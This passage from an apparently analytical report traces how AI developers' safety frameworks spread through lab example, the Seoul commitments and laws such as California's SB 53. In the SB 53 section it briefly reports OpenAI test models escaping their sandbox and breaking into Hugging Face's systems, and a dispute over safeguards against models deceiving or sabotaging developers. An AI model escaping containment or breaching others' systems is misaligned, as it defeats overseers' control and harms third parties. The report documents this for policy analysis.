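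On 26 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI (2023) announced in a statement for the British AI safety summit that it was developing the Preparedness Framework and setting up a team to run it. It listed cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy as the risks it planned to track. These are close to the four areas in the finished version. OpenAI has not said when the work began, and five weeks was long enough for it to read Anthropic's policy and decide to write its own.

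Parts of the practice were older. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. The first model it reviewed was GPT-4, released in March 2023. Before the release, outside experts tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and the Alignment Research Center tested whether it could replicate itself. OpenAI said the board already had some features of a responsible scaling policy, but covered only the release of models, not their training.

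OpenAI also explained that it preferred the name "Preparedness Framework" to "responsible scaling policy" because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. That objection doesn't really fit the earlier documents from METR and Anthropic, which both defined "scaling" to include improvements from better methods as well as from more computing power. OpenAI evidently knew the earlier proposals and wanted its own policy to be distinct.

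Google DeepMind also had a team exploring safety frameworks for future models, according to its 27 October reply to a request the British government had made in September (Google DeepMind, 2023). One approach the team was considering would sort models into risk categories, each with recommended safeguards. DeepMind was already developing tests for dangerous abilities and had published a paper on testing for extreme risks. An internal council had been reviewing its projects for more than five years. As with OpenAI, it isn't clear whether the team's work on a framework had started before 19 September.

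*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced DeepMind's finished framework, said that it built on the company's own research on testing and followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", almost exactly the heading under which DeepMind had answered the British government. It did not name Anthropic or METR as the framework's model. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the framework came out a week before a summit in Seoul where DeepMind planned to discuss it. The summit gave the company a reason to finish by then.

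Five months later, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind called the framework similar to Anthropic's and OpenAI's, the clearest sign that DeepMind's staff had their competitors in mind. They were pleased to have shown that the approach "can work for large tech companies in addition to small startups". This fits Amodei's idea that a developer can show others that a practice is workable, but Shah and colleagues did not say that the earlier policies had persuaded Google to write its own.

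### Anthropic's rank in September 2023

Anthropic was behind OpenAI throughout the three months when OpenAI wrote and published its framework. Anthropic's best model trailed GPT-4 by about five points on Epoch AI's index, and the company caught up only when it released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, almost a year after GPT-4 came out. A commenter under the forum post *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* doubted that the release would speed up the race much, since Anthropic was claiming only a small advantage over a year-old model.

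Whether or not OpenAI was following Anthropic, its adoption of a similar policy doesn't support the idea that a lab has to be in first place before others will copy it. If OpenAI was following Anthropic, then the leading developer took a safety practice from a lab well behind it, and the claim that labs copy only the leader is false. If OpenAI was instead responding to METR or to governments, then Anthropic had little to do with the best-known success of the race to the top.

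Google DeepMind's decision is harder to interpret. In September 2023 its best public model scored below Anthropic's on the same index. Anthropic also held first place for about five weeks in early 2024, while DeepMind was presumably still working on its framework. By the time DeepMind published that framework, OpenAI had had one for five months. DeepMind could have been following the lab that started the practice, the lab with the best models, or both.

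Defenders of the frontier version can reply that Anthropic was close enough to count. It was second on the index, and the other major developers treated it as a peer. That summer it had joined other developers in making voluntary commitments to the White House, and had co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the RSP it wrote of "Claude 2 and similar frontier models" as though there were no important gap. People at OpenAI were unlikely to ignore Anthropic just because its best model trailed theirs by a few points on an index that was compiled later.

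This reply is probably right in substance, but it concedes a lot. If a lab that needs almost a year to match the leader is close enough, then a lab doesn't need to be level with the leader or only a few months behind. Anthropic was one of a handful of developers that took each other seriously. Staying in that group costs money, but not necessarily as much as competing for first place.

The reply may be stronger for the present than for 2023. In 2023, so few companies were building very capable models that Anthropic could be months behind and still come second. By 2026, the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones on average, so a lab as far behind as Anthropic was in 2023 would be offering a worse model than one anyone could download. This case doesn't show whether competitors would still copy that lab's safety policies.

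The invented example of how much leading is worth assumed that rivals would take 18 months to copy a near-frontier lab, but OpenAI took three months to publish its framework and DeepMind took eight. If eight or nine months were typical, leading would save little time, and a rise of under 2% in everyone's risk would cancel its benefit in that example. But these are delays in publishing a document, which might not reduce risk. No comparable framework started at the leading lab in the same period, so the delays don't show how much faster one would have spread from there.

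### What Anthropic's example probably changed

The forum post *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, written before DeepMind published its framework, includes the argument that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had improved OpenAI's alignment research and commitments. It also raises the question of whether DeepMind would eventually publish its own policy. DeepMind soon did, which fits the argument, but its team had been exploring a framework since at least the previous October.

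The best case for Anthropic is that it turned a proposal into something other companies could compare themselves with. METR could recommend a policy but had no models of its own to apply one to, so a developer had to go first. Anthropic worked out and published safety levels, testing intervals and rules for its board. It also publicly promised to stop training under certain conditions, whereas OpenAI's existing safety board had no role in decisions to stop training. The limits OpenAI set on further development in December went beyond its earlier arrangements in the same direction as Anthropic's policy, though not as far.

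OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have published something like a safety framework by the middle of 2024 even if Anthropic had not. Both companies were already testing for dangerous abilities, METR was promoting the policies, and the British government was asking developers what they were doing. OpenAI had also worked with METR's parent organisation before Anthropic had a policy. Anthropic's policy probably led OpenAI to publish its own some months earlier and to make it more specific, and it may be the reason OpenAI's policy covered training at all. Its effect on DeepMind is more doubtful.

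Anthropic's models played a limited part in the spread of these policies. A promise to stop training at a dangerous level means little from a lab that will reach that level years after everyone else, because others will already have built the dangerous models. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 rules to become a real constraint within a year or two, so it was making a promise it might soon have to keep, and it did turn on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. A lab in second or third place could also make a promise that it might soon have to keep.

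Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its RSP announcement that working with frontier models had consistently been essential to developing new ways of reducing risk. The RSP's origin only partly supports this, because METR's researchers needed access to frontier models but did not need to build any. They had learned what to test for by examining other companies' models, including GPT-4 before its release.

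There is less evidence that the first frameworks changed what OpenAI and DeepMind did. The example scorecard that OpenAI published in December 2023 had the letter X in place of test results. DeepMind had already tested Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities and reported the results, so its testing does not seem to have depended on having a framework. It also believed its models at the time could not pose the severe risks, so its framework did not yet require it to withhold or secure anything. Anthropic has since written that some companies added filters, similar to its own ASL-3 defences, to block biological-weapons requests. That would count as adoption in practice, but it came well after the first frameworks.

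## What government summits added: Bletchley and Seoul

By 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published its policy, three developers had a safety framework. On 21 May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish one. By the end of March 2025, twelve developers had one. If that promise explains most of the increase, governments without frontier models of their own did more than any leading lab to spread the industry's best-known safety practice.

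### The White House commitments of 2023

Governments asked AI companies for safety promises before any company had published a framework. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, to report what their models can and cannot do, to study risks to society, and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change.

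None of this amounted to a safety framework, because no company had to name an ability too dangerous to release or say what would make it stop. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company well behind the frontier could have signed it without having to do anything for years. In September the White House changed the threshold to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

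Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the sixteen companies had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

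The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some may have had good security without disclosing it, since the study counted only public evidence. Some of the high scores are just as uninformative, because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Companies near the frontier had therefore done more, or at least published more. But Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023, so they couldn't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. They suspected that the seven companies that signed first did better because the commitments already suited the way they worked.

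### From Bletchley to Seoul

In September 2023, the same month that Anthropic published its policy, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In a statement for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had published its Preparedness Framework "following the Bletchley summit" and that the framework matched its commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI mentioned neither Anthropic nor METR. The statement is weak evidence about why OpenAI acted, because a company addressing governments has reason to credit them, and OpenAI had announced the framework a week before the Bletchley summit opened.

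The Bletchley request produced few frameworks. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind published one in the six months between the two summits, and DeepMind did so just days before Seoul.

Four developers also agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but the promise had no deadline. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British government's new AI Safety Institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (Computer Weekly, 2024).

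The Seoul promise did have one. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories undertook to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Each company was to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and give examples;
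- describe the safeguards that would keep its models below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model crossed one;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard was good enough;
- assign responsibility for all this inside the company, and say what part outsiders play in checking it.

The text set no penalties, and nobody was appointed to check compliance. It applied only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models could argue for doing little. Companies could change their approach as the science developed if they publicly explained why.

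These terms follow the outline that METR recommended to developers and Anthropic was the first to adopt. The British government knew that some companies already had such policies, since its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024), says that companies will publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". In it, Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, welcomed the commitments as a step toward wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

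The British government then helped companies keep the promise. In November 2024 its AI Safety Institute held a two-day conference near San Francisco. The institute planned for experts from the signatory companies and research organisations to discuss how to design frameworks and put them into effect.

### Who published, and when

According to the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine developers published a framework after Seoul. The table also shows whether each framework sets capability thresholds and whether it says when the company would stop developing a model.

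| Company | First published | Signed the Seoul commitments | Sets capability thresholds | Says when it would stop development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Summer 2024 | Later | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | May 2024 | No | No |
| Meta | February 2025 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | February 2025 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | February 2025 | May 2024 | No | No |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
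| Amazon | February 2025 | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | May 2024 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | Later | No | Yes |

Six of the nine appeared in the month of the deadline, and Nvidia's was out by the end of March. In the sixteen months before the deadline month, only four companies had followed Anthropic: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver. No other company did in the nine months after March, since METR still counted twelve frameworks in December 2025. Meta published about 17 months after Anthropic, when OpenAI's framework had been available for more than a year.

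Many signatories missed the deadline. By March 2025, four companies had joined the original sixteen. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing rules without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, bringing the total to eight of the twenty.

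The latest check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine developers by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. At the start of June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework. The index found that none of the companies it covers had newly published one.

### How good the frameworks were

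Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks technology companies' promises, reported on the sixteen original signatories. Ten had failed to fulfil at least one part of the commitments, and six of those got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. The group found vague thresholds even at companies that had published on time.

The new frameworks were weakest on the most demanding parts of the Seoul text. METR found that the three earliest frameworks all had thresholds, conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development. When it first examined the nine newer ones, in March 2025, six had thresholds, five had conditions for halting release, and only four had conditions for halting development. By December, Nvidia had added conditions for halting development and xAI had added conditions for halting release. All nine, by contrast, explained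 how the company would update the framework.

Some of the wording commits the companies to very little. Meta promised to protect a dangerous model from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Cohere's framework deals mainly with harms to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and rejects the risk of models replicating themselves as too poorly studied. Google DeepMind revised its own framework that February, and warned that it might not follow the framework unless other developers did something similar.

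*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment. It scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving less credit for a vague "may consider" than for a firm promise. The median score was 18%. The table shows these scores alongside those for the White House commitments and the Future of Life Institute panel's 2026 grades for safety frameworks.

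| Company | White House commitments met, end of 2024 | SaferAI framework score, 2025 | Framework grade, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Not a signatory | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | D |
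| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | Not a signatory | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | Not a signatory | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not a signatory | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | No framework | F |

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard rather than one AI companies could easily meet. The ranking also partly reflects who helped write the frameworks. G42, an Emirati company whose models were far from the frontier, came third with a framework that SaferAI had contributed to. SaferAI's involvement is a possible conflict of interest, but it also suggests that a company can get a relatively good policy by asking specialists for help, whatever the quality of its models.

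Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing answer to each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. All the companies could read each other's frameworks, so a strong race to the top should have closed much of this gap. For example, one criterion was having an executive with specific responsibility for risk. Anthropic had given an officer this kind of role in its first policy in 2023, and its framework scored 75% on the criterion. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed Anthropic in publishing a framework but not in giving an officer this role, although doing so is easy compared with delaying a model.

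### What companies did differently

A company's framework can score well even if the company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues assessed each framework as written and warned that a company might not follow through. Their example was xAI, which had promised to share the results of its safety tests but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on them. xAI had met the Seoul deadline with a draft framework in February that set numerical thresholds. Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds. In August, xAI published its final framework, leaving out the thresholds that might have restrained a product.

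The *AI Safety Index* tries to judge companies' practices as well as their documents. Its researchers collect public evidence and survey the companies, and a panel of seven outside experts grades the results. For the Seoul commitments, the index lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's rating relies on the company's own survey answer, and the panel could not verify what companies told it. The panel also found that xAI had no procedure linking a failed test to a release decision.

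Signing the commitments seems to have made no difference to companies that then published nothing. Z.ai, which signed, got the same D- for its safety framework as Alibaba, which did not, and the index attributes both grades mostly to Chinese regulation. Mistral signed and got an F, as did DeepSeek, which had not signed. Even the companies with the best grades had retreated from the most demanding promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold.

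The clearest change in conduct was government testing of models. After the slow start that Politico reported, OpenAI made agreements with the British and American AI safety institutes, which then tested its o1-preview and o1 models. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic had a similar agreement with the American institute, and that no other company among the sixteen had met the commitment to share information with the government. A lab could not have spread this practice by example alone, because it needed a government to do the testing. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* notes that the first national AI safety institutes were set up around the time of Bletchley.

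### Deadline or example

The publication dates are the best evidence that the Seoul deadline caused the wave of frameworks. If companies had been gradually following the example of Anthropic or OpenAI, they would have published at scattered times, some of them after March 2025. The European Union's AI Act also put pressure on companies, but its duties for developers of general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025, so a company preparing mainly for that law had no reason to hurry in February.

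The behavior of companies that stayed out of the agreement also suggests that signing led companies to publish. Alibaba and DeepSeek could read the same frameworks as Meta and Amazon, but they neither signed nor published. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because companies already willing to write a framework were more likely to sign, and the two that stayed out were both Chinese. Magic is a possible counterexample, because it may have published before it committed to anything. Its framework came out in the summer of 2024, but the British government did not add further signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, until 7 February 2025.

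Companies published their safety frameworks even though France, which hosted the February 2025 summit in Paris, had turned the meeting toward investment and economic growth and was not pressing them to publish. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, describes companies presenting their frameworks in hotels around the city, away from the main event. A public promise with a deadline evidently kept some force after the host government had lost interest, perhaps because outsiders such as The Midas Project could easily count who had kept it. The promise was also easy to keep, since a company could meet it with a short document that restricted nothing it was planning to do.

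Defenders of the race to the top can reply that governments could ask for safety frameworks only because a few labs had already written them. The difference between the White House and Seoul commitments supports this. In July 2023, when no company had published a framework, the White House asked for testing and reporting but not for thresholds or a promise to stop. Ten months later, when three frameworks had been published, the Seoul commitments included both. Governments could have taken the idea directly from METR, but executives would probably have been slower to agree to a plan that no company had tried. Makanju's comment also shows that OpenAI saw the commitments as a way to extend what it was already doing.

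Both explanations can be right. The early frameworks gave governments most of the content of the Seoul commitments, and the deadline explains why most of the later companies adopted frameworks and when they did so. On this reading, a lab had to set an example before governments could ask everyone to follow it, but that lab did not have to be in the lead. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI when it published the first framework. It was behind again in early February 2025, by about seven months at the recent rate of progress. OpenAI's adoption in December 2023 may have mattered more to the other companies, since it was hard to call frameworks a handicap once the company with the best models had one.

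A lab also gains less by leading when governments set a common deadline, because companies that wait for the deadline will publish at about the same time whichever lab went first. So for most of the nine later adopters, Anthropic would probably have saved almost no time by being in first place.

However, counting companies exaggerates what governments achieved. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the most capable models in May 2024, and all three already had frameworks. Of the companies that came later, Naver, Cohere and G42 were building models much less likely to cause a catastrophe. Meta and xAI were more important additions, but xAI's framework did little to restrain it. The most worrying absence is Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI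 safety" in the UK government's announcement, but by June 2026 the company had not produced a framework, even though it had signed the commitments and twelve other developers had produced theirs.

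## Laws that made safety frameworks compulsory

Companies that broke their Seoul promises faced no penalty. California, New York and the European Union have since made much the same promise a legal duty, which applies to developers whether or not they respect the lab that started the practice.

### What each law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a covered developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the dangers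 of using a model inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.

These large developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers below the revenue threshold have to publish only basic facts about each model. Both groups must report critical safety incidents to the state, and neither may mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish staff who report serious dangers.

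New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, but the final text largely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the new version has the same thresholds and framework language as SB 53. New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and is setting up an office that can write further rules.

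The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". This compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue threshold. Developers must test such models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework and send it to the European Commission, along with a report on each model. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has pointed out that the European disclosures go privately to a government agency, while California's are public.

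| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for a framework | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The Commission |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
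| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Illinois has also passed a law of this kind, making it the third state to do so, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### What lawmakers took from the companies

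SB 53 builds on voluntary practice. In the law's opening findings, the legislature stated that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some were not reporting enough. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and other companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted the letter in its analysis of the bill.

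Much of what these laws require predates them. Anthropic's first policy already had capability thresholds, matching safeguards and rules for protecting model weights. A developer can meet its duty to report on a new model by publishing a system card, the safety document that labs were already releasing with their models.

But California left out the most demanding part of the early frameworks. None of the ten topics requires a company to say when it would stop developing a model or refuse to release one. A company only has to review its safeguards as part of the decision to release. SB 53 is weaker on this point than the Seoul commitments.

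The EU code requires more. A company that signs the safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and must not proceed with a model whose risk exceeds that level. The company sets the level itself, using tiers of capability with a safety margin similar to the buffers in Anthropic's and DeepMind's first frameworks. The code also covers harmful manipulation, a risk close to the "persuasion" category in OpenAI's first framework.

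The labs had less influence on other clauses. The Assembly committee traced SB 53 to an earlier California bill, the EU's AI Act, and a report by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had appointed. The experts had recommended incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and independent evaluation. A draft of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to satisfy opponents.

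### Which developers the laws reach

SB 53 applies mainly to companies that already had frameworks. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that their models might later become dangerous and need another law. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups objected that small companies could build risky models too, and cited DeepSeek. Newsom's experts had raised the same problem.

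The main change for developers above both thresholds is that they can now face penalties. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report it had promised, critics could only complain. Under SB 53, a large developer that did the same would risk a lawsuit from California's attorney general.

The EU's lower threshold covers companies that had not followed other labs' example. Mistral, a French developer well behind the frontier, signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework. It also signed the EU code, so it must give the Commission a framework for any model above the threshold. Because companies send these documents to the Commission privately, outsiders can't easily tell whether Mistral has complied. By June 2026, the EU's duties had applied for ten months and California's for five. Mistral still had no public framework, and no other company in the Future of Life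 Institute's index had newly published one.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the chapters on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, which must show in another way that it complies. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

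The clearest changes so far are in companies' documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to accompany its responsible scaling policy, as Nathan Calvin of Encode AI noted in the list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces. There is little public evidence that either law has changed what a company tests or withholds.

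### The first tests of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks, against the developer with the most capable public model at the time. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated a "high" risk for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developer, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, though it admitted that it had no definitive test.

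Before January 2026, OpenAI's framework was voluntary, and a disagreement about its wording was a matter for critics and journalists. Under the law, a breach could now lead to a fine, which is one reason a company might prefer vague wording. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The law's second test exposed a gap. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that an official at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 counts an incident as critical only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped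 Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that the law also excludes behaviour in some safety tests.

Legislators may have created this gap in September 2025. One of the late changes that the Assembly committee listed had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, responded to the break-in by asking California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and was the first major lab to ask for changes. A public accident seems a more likely cause of this reversal than Anthropic's example, which had been available for nearly a year.

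California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun building an AI accountability programme by February 2026 (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident he announced an investigation, and in late September he was quoted as "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). But the state has no routine way of checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At an August hearing on the hack, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

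### Anthropic's part in California's laws

Amodei lists Anthropic's support for SB 53 first among the sacrifices the company has made for safety. In the October post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that Anthropic "played a key role" when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. He now considers transparency insufficient, but in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic backed transparency laws first because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so stricter rules might have missed the real dangers.

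Other accounts give Anthropic a smaller part. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. When Wiener added the transparency requirements in July 2025, he credited the governor's experts in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He later told KQED that he had worked hard with Newsom to produce a bill the governor would sign. The Assembly committee listed more than fifty supporters, including trade unions, parents' groups and the University of California. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list.

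That made its support especially useful against claims that the bill would damage the industry. But Anthropic's letter describes the bill as it stood after the September cuts, which had also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The letter praises the bill and doesn't ask legislators to restore anything. Anthropic may have pressed for more in private, as Amodei says. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry, which is consistent with Amodei's claim that Anthropic was not the obstacle.

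The company did less to help SB 1047, Wiener's stricter bill of 2024. SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan before training, a way to shut a model down and an outside auditor. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Advocacy groups sponsored the bill, as they did SB 53, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It also drew on existing practice, and Assembly staff wrote in an analysis that its risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

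In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only if Wiener amended it, and asked him to remove the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of its requests. In August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. OpenAI and eight members of Congress from California opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, so model size was probably not his only concern.

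Anthropic's work on a federal law has drawn more criticism. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal published with Amodei's essay, called for independent evaluation of models and a government power to block dangerous ones. It said Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the proposal. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

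The leaked bill would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some respects and weaker in others. Because of the state law it would have displaced, he did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the bill better. A lab with enough influence to help pass a safety law can also help replace it with a weaker one.

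### Whether lobbying needs frontier status

Someone who wants Anthropic to stay at the frontier could accept that laws spread safety practices but argue that these laws depend on a powerful lab's support. California offers some evidence for this, since SB 1047 failed with Anthropic's hesitant support and SB 53 passed with its full support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares laws and bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed and modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. If so, a lab that improves industry practice also raises the standard that legislators can realistically impose.

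However, the two California bills differed in much more than Anthropic's support. SB 53 dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It also followed a report that the governor had commissioned. With so many differences, nobody can say how much Anthropic's letter mattered. If political influence depended only on the quality of a company's models, OpenAI's opposition should have mattered at least as much as Anthropic's support.

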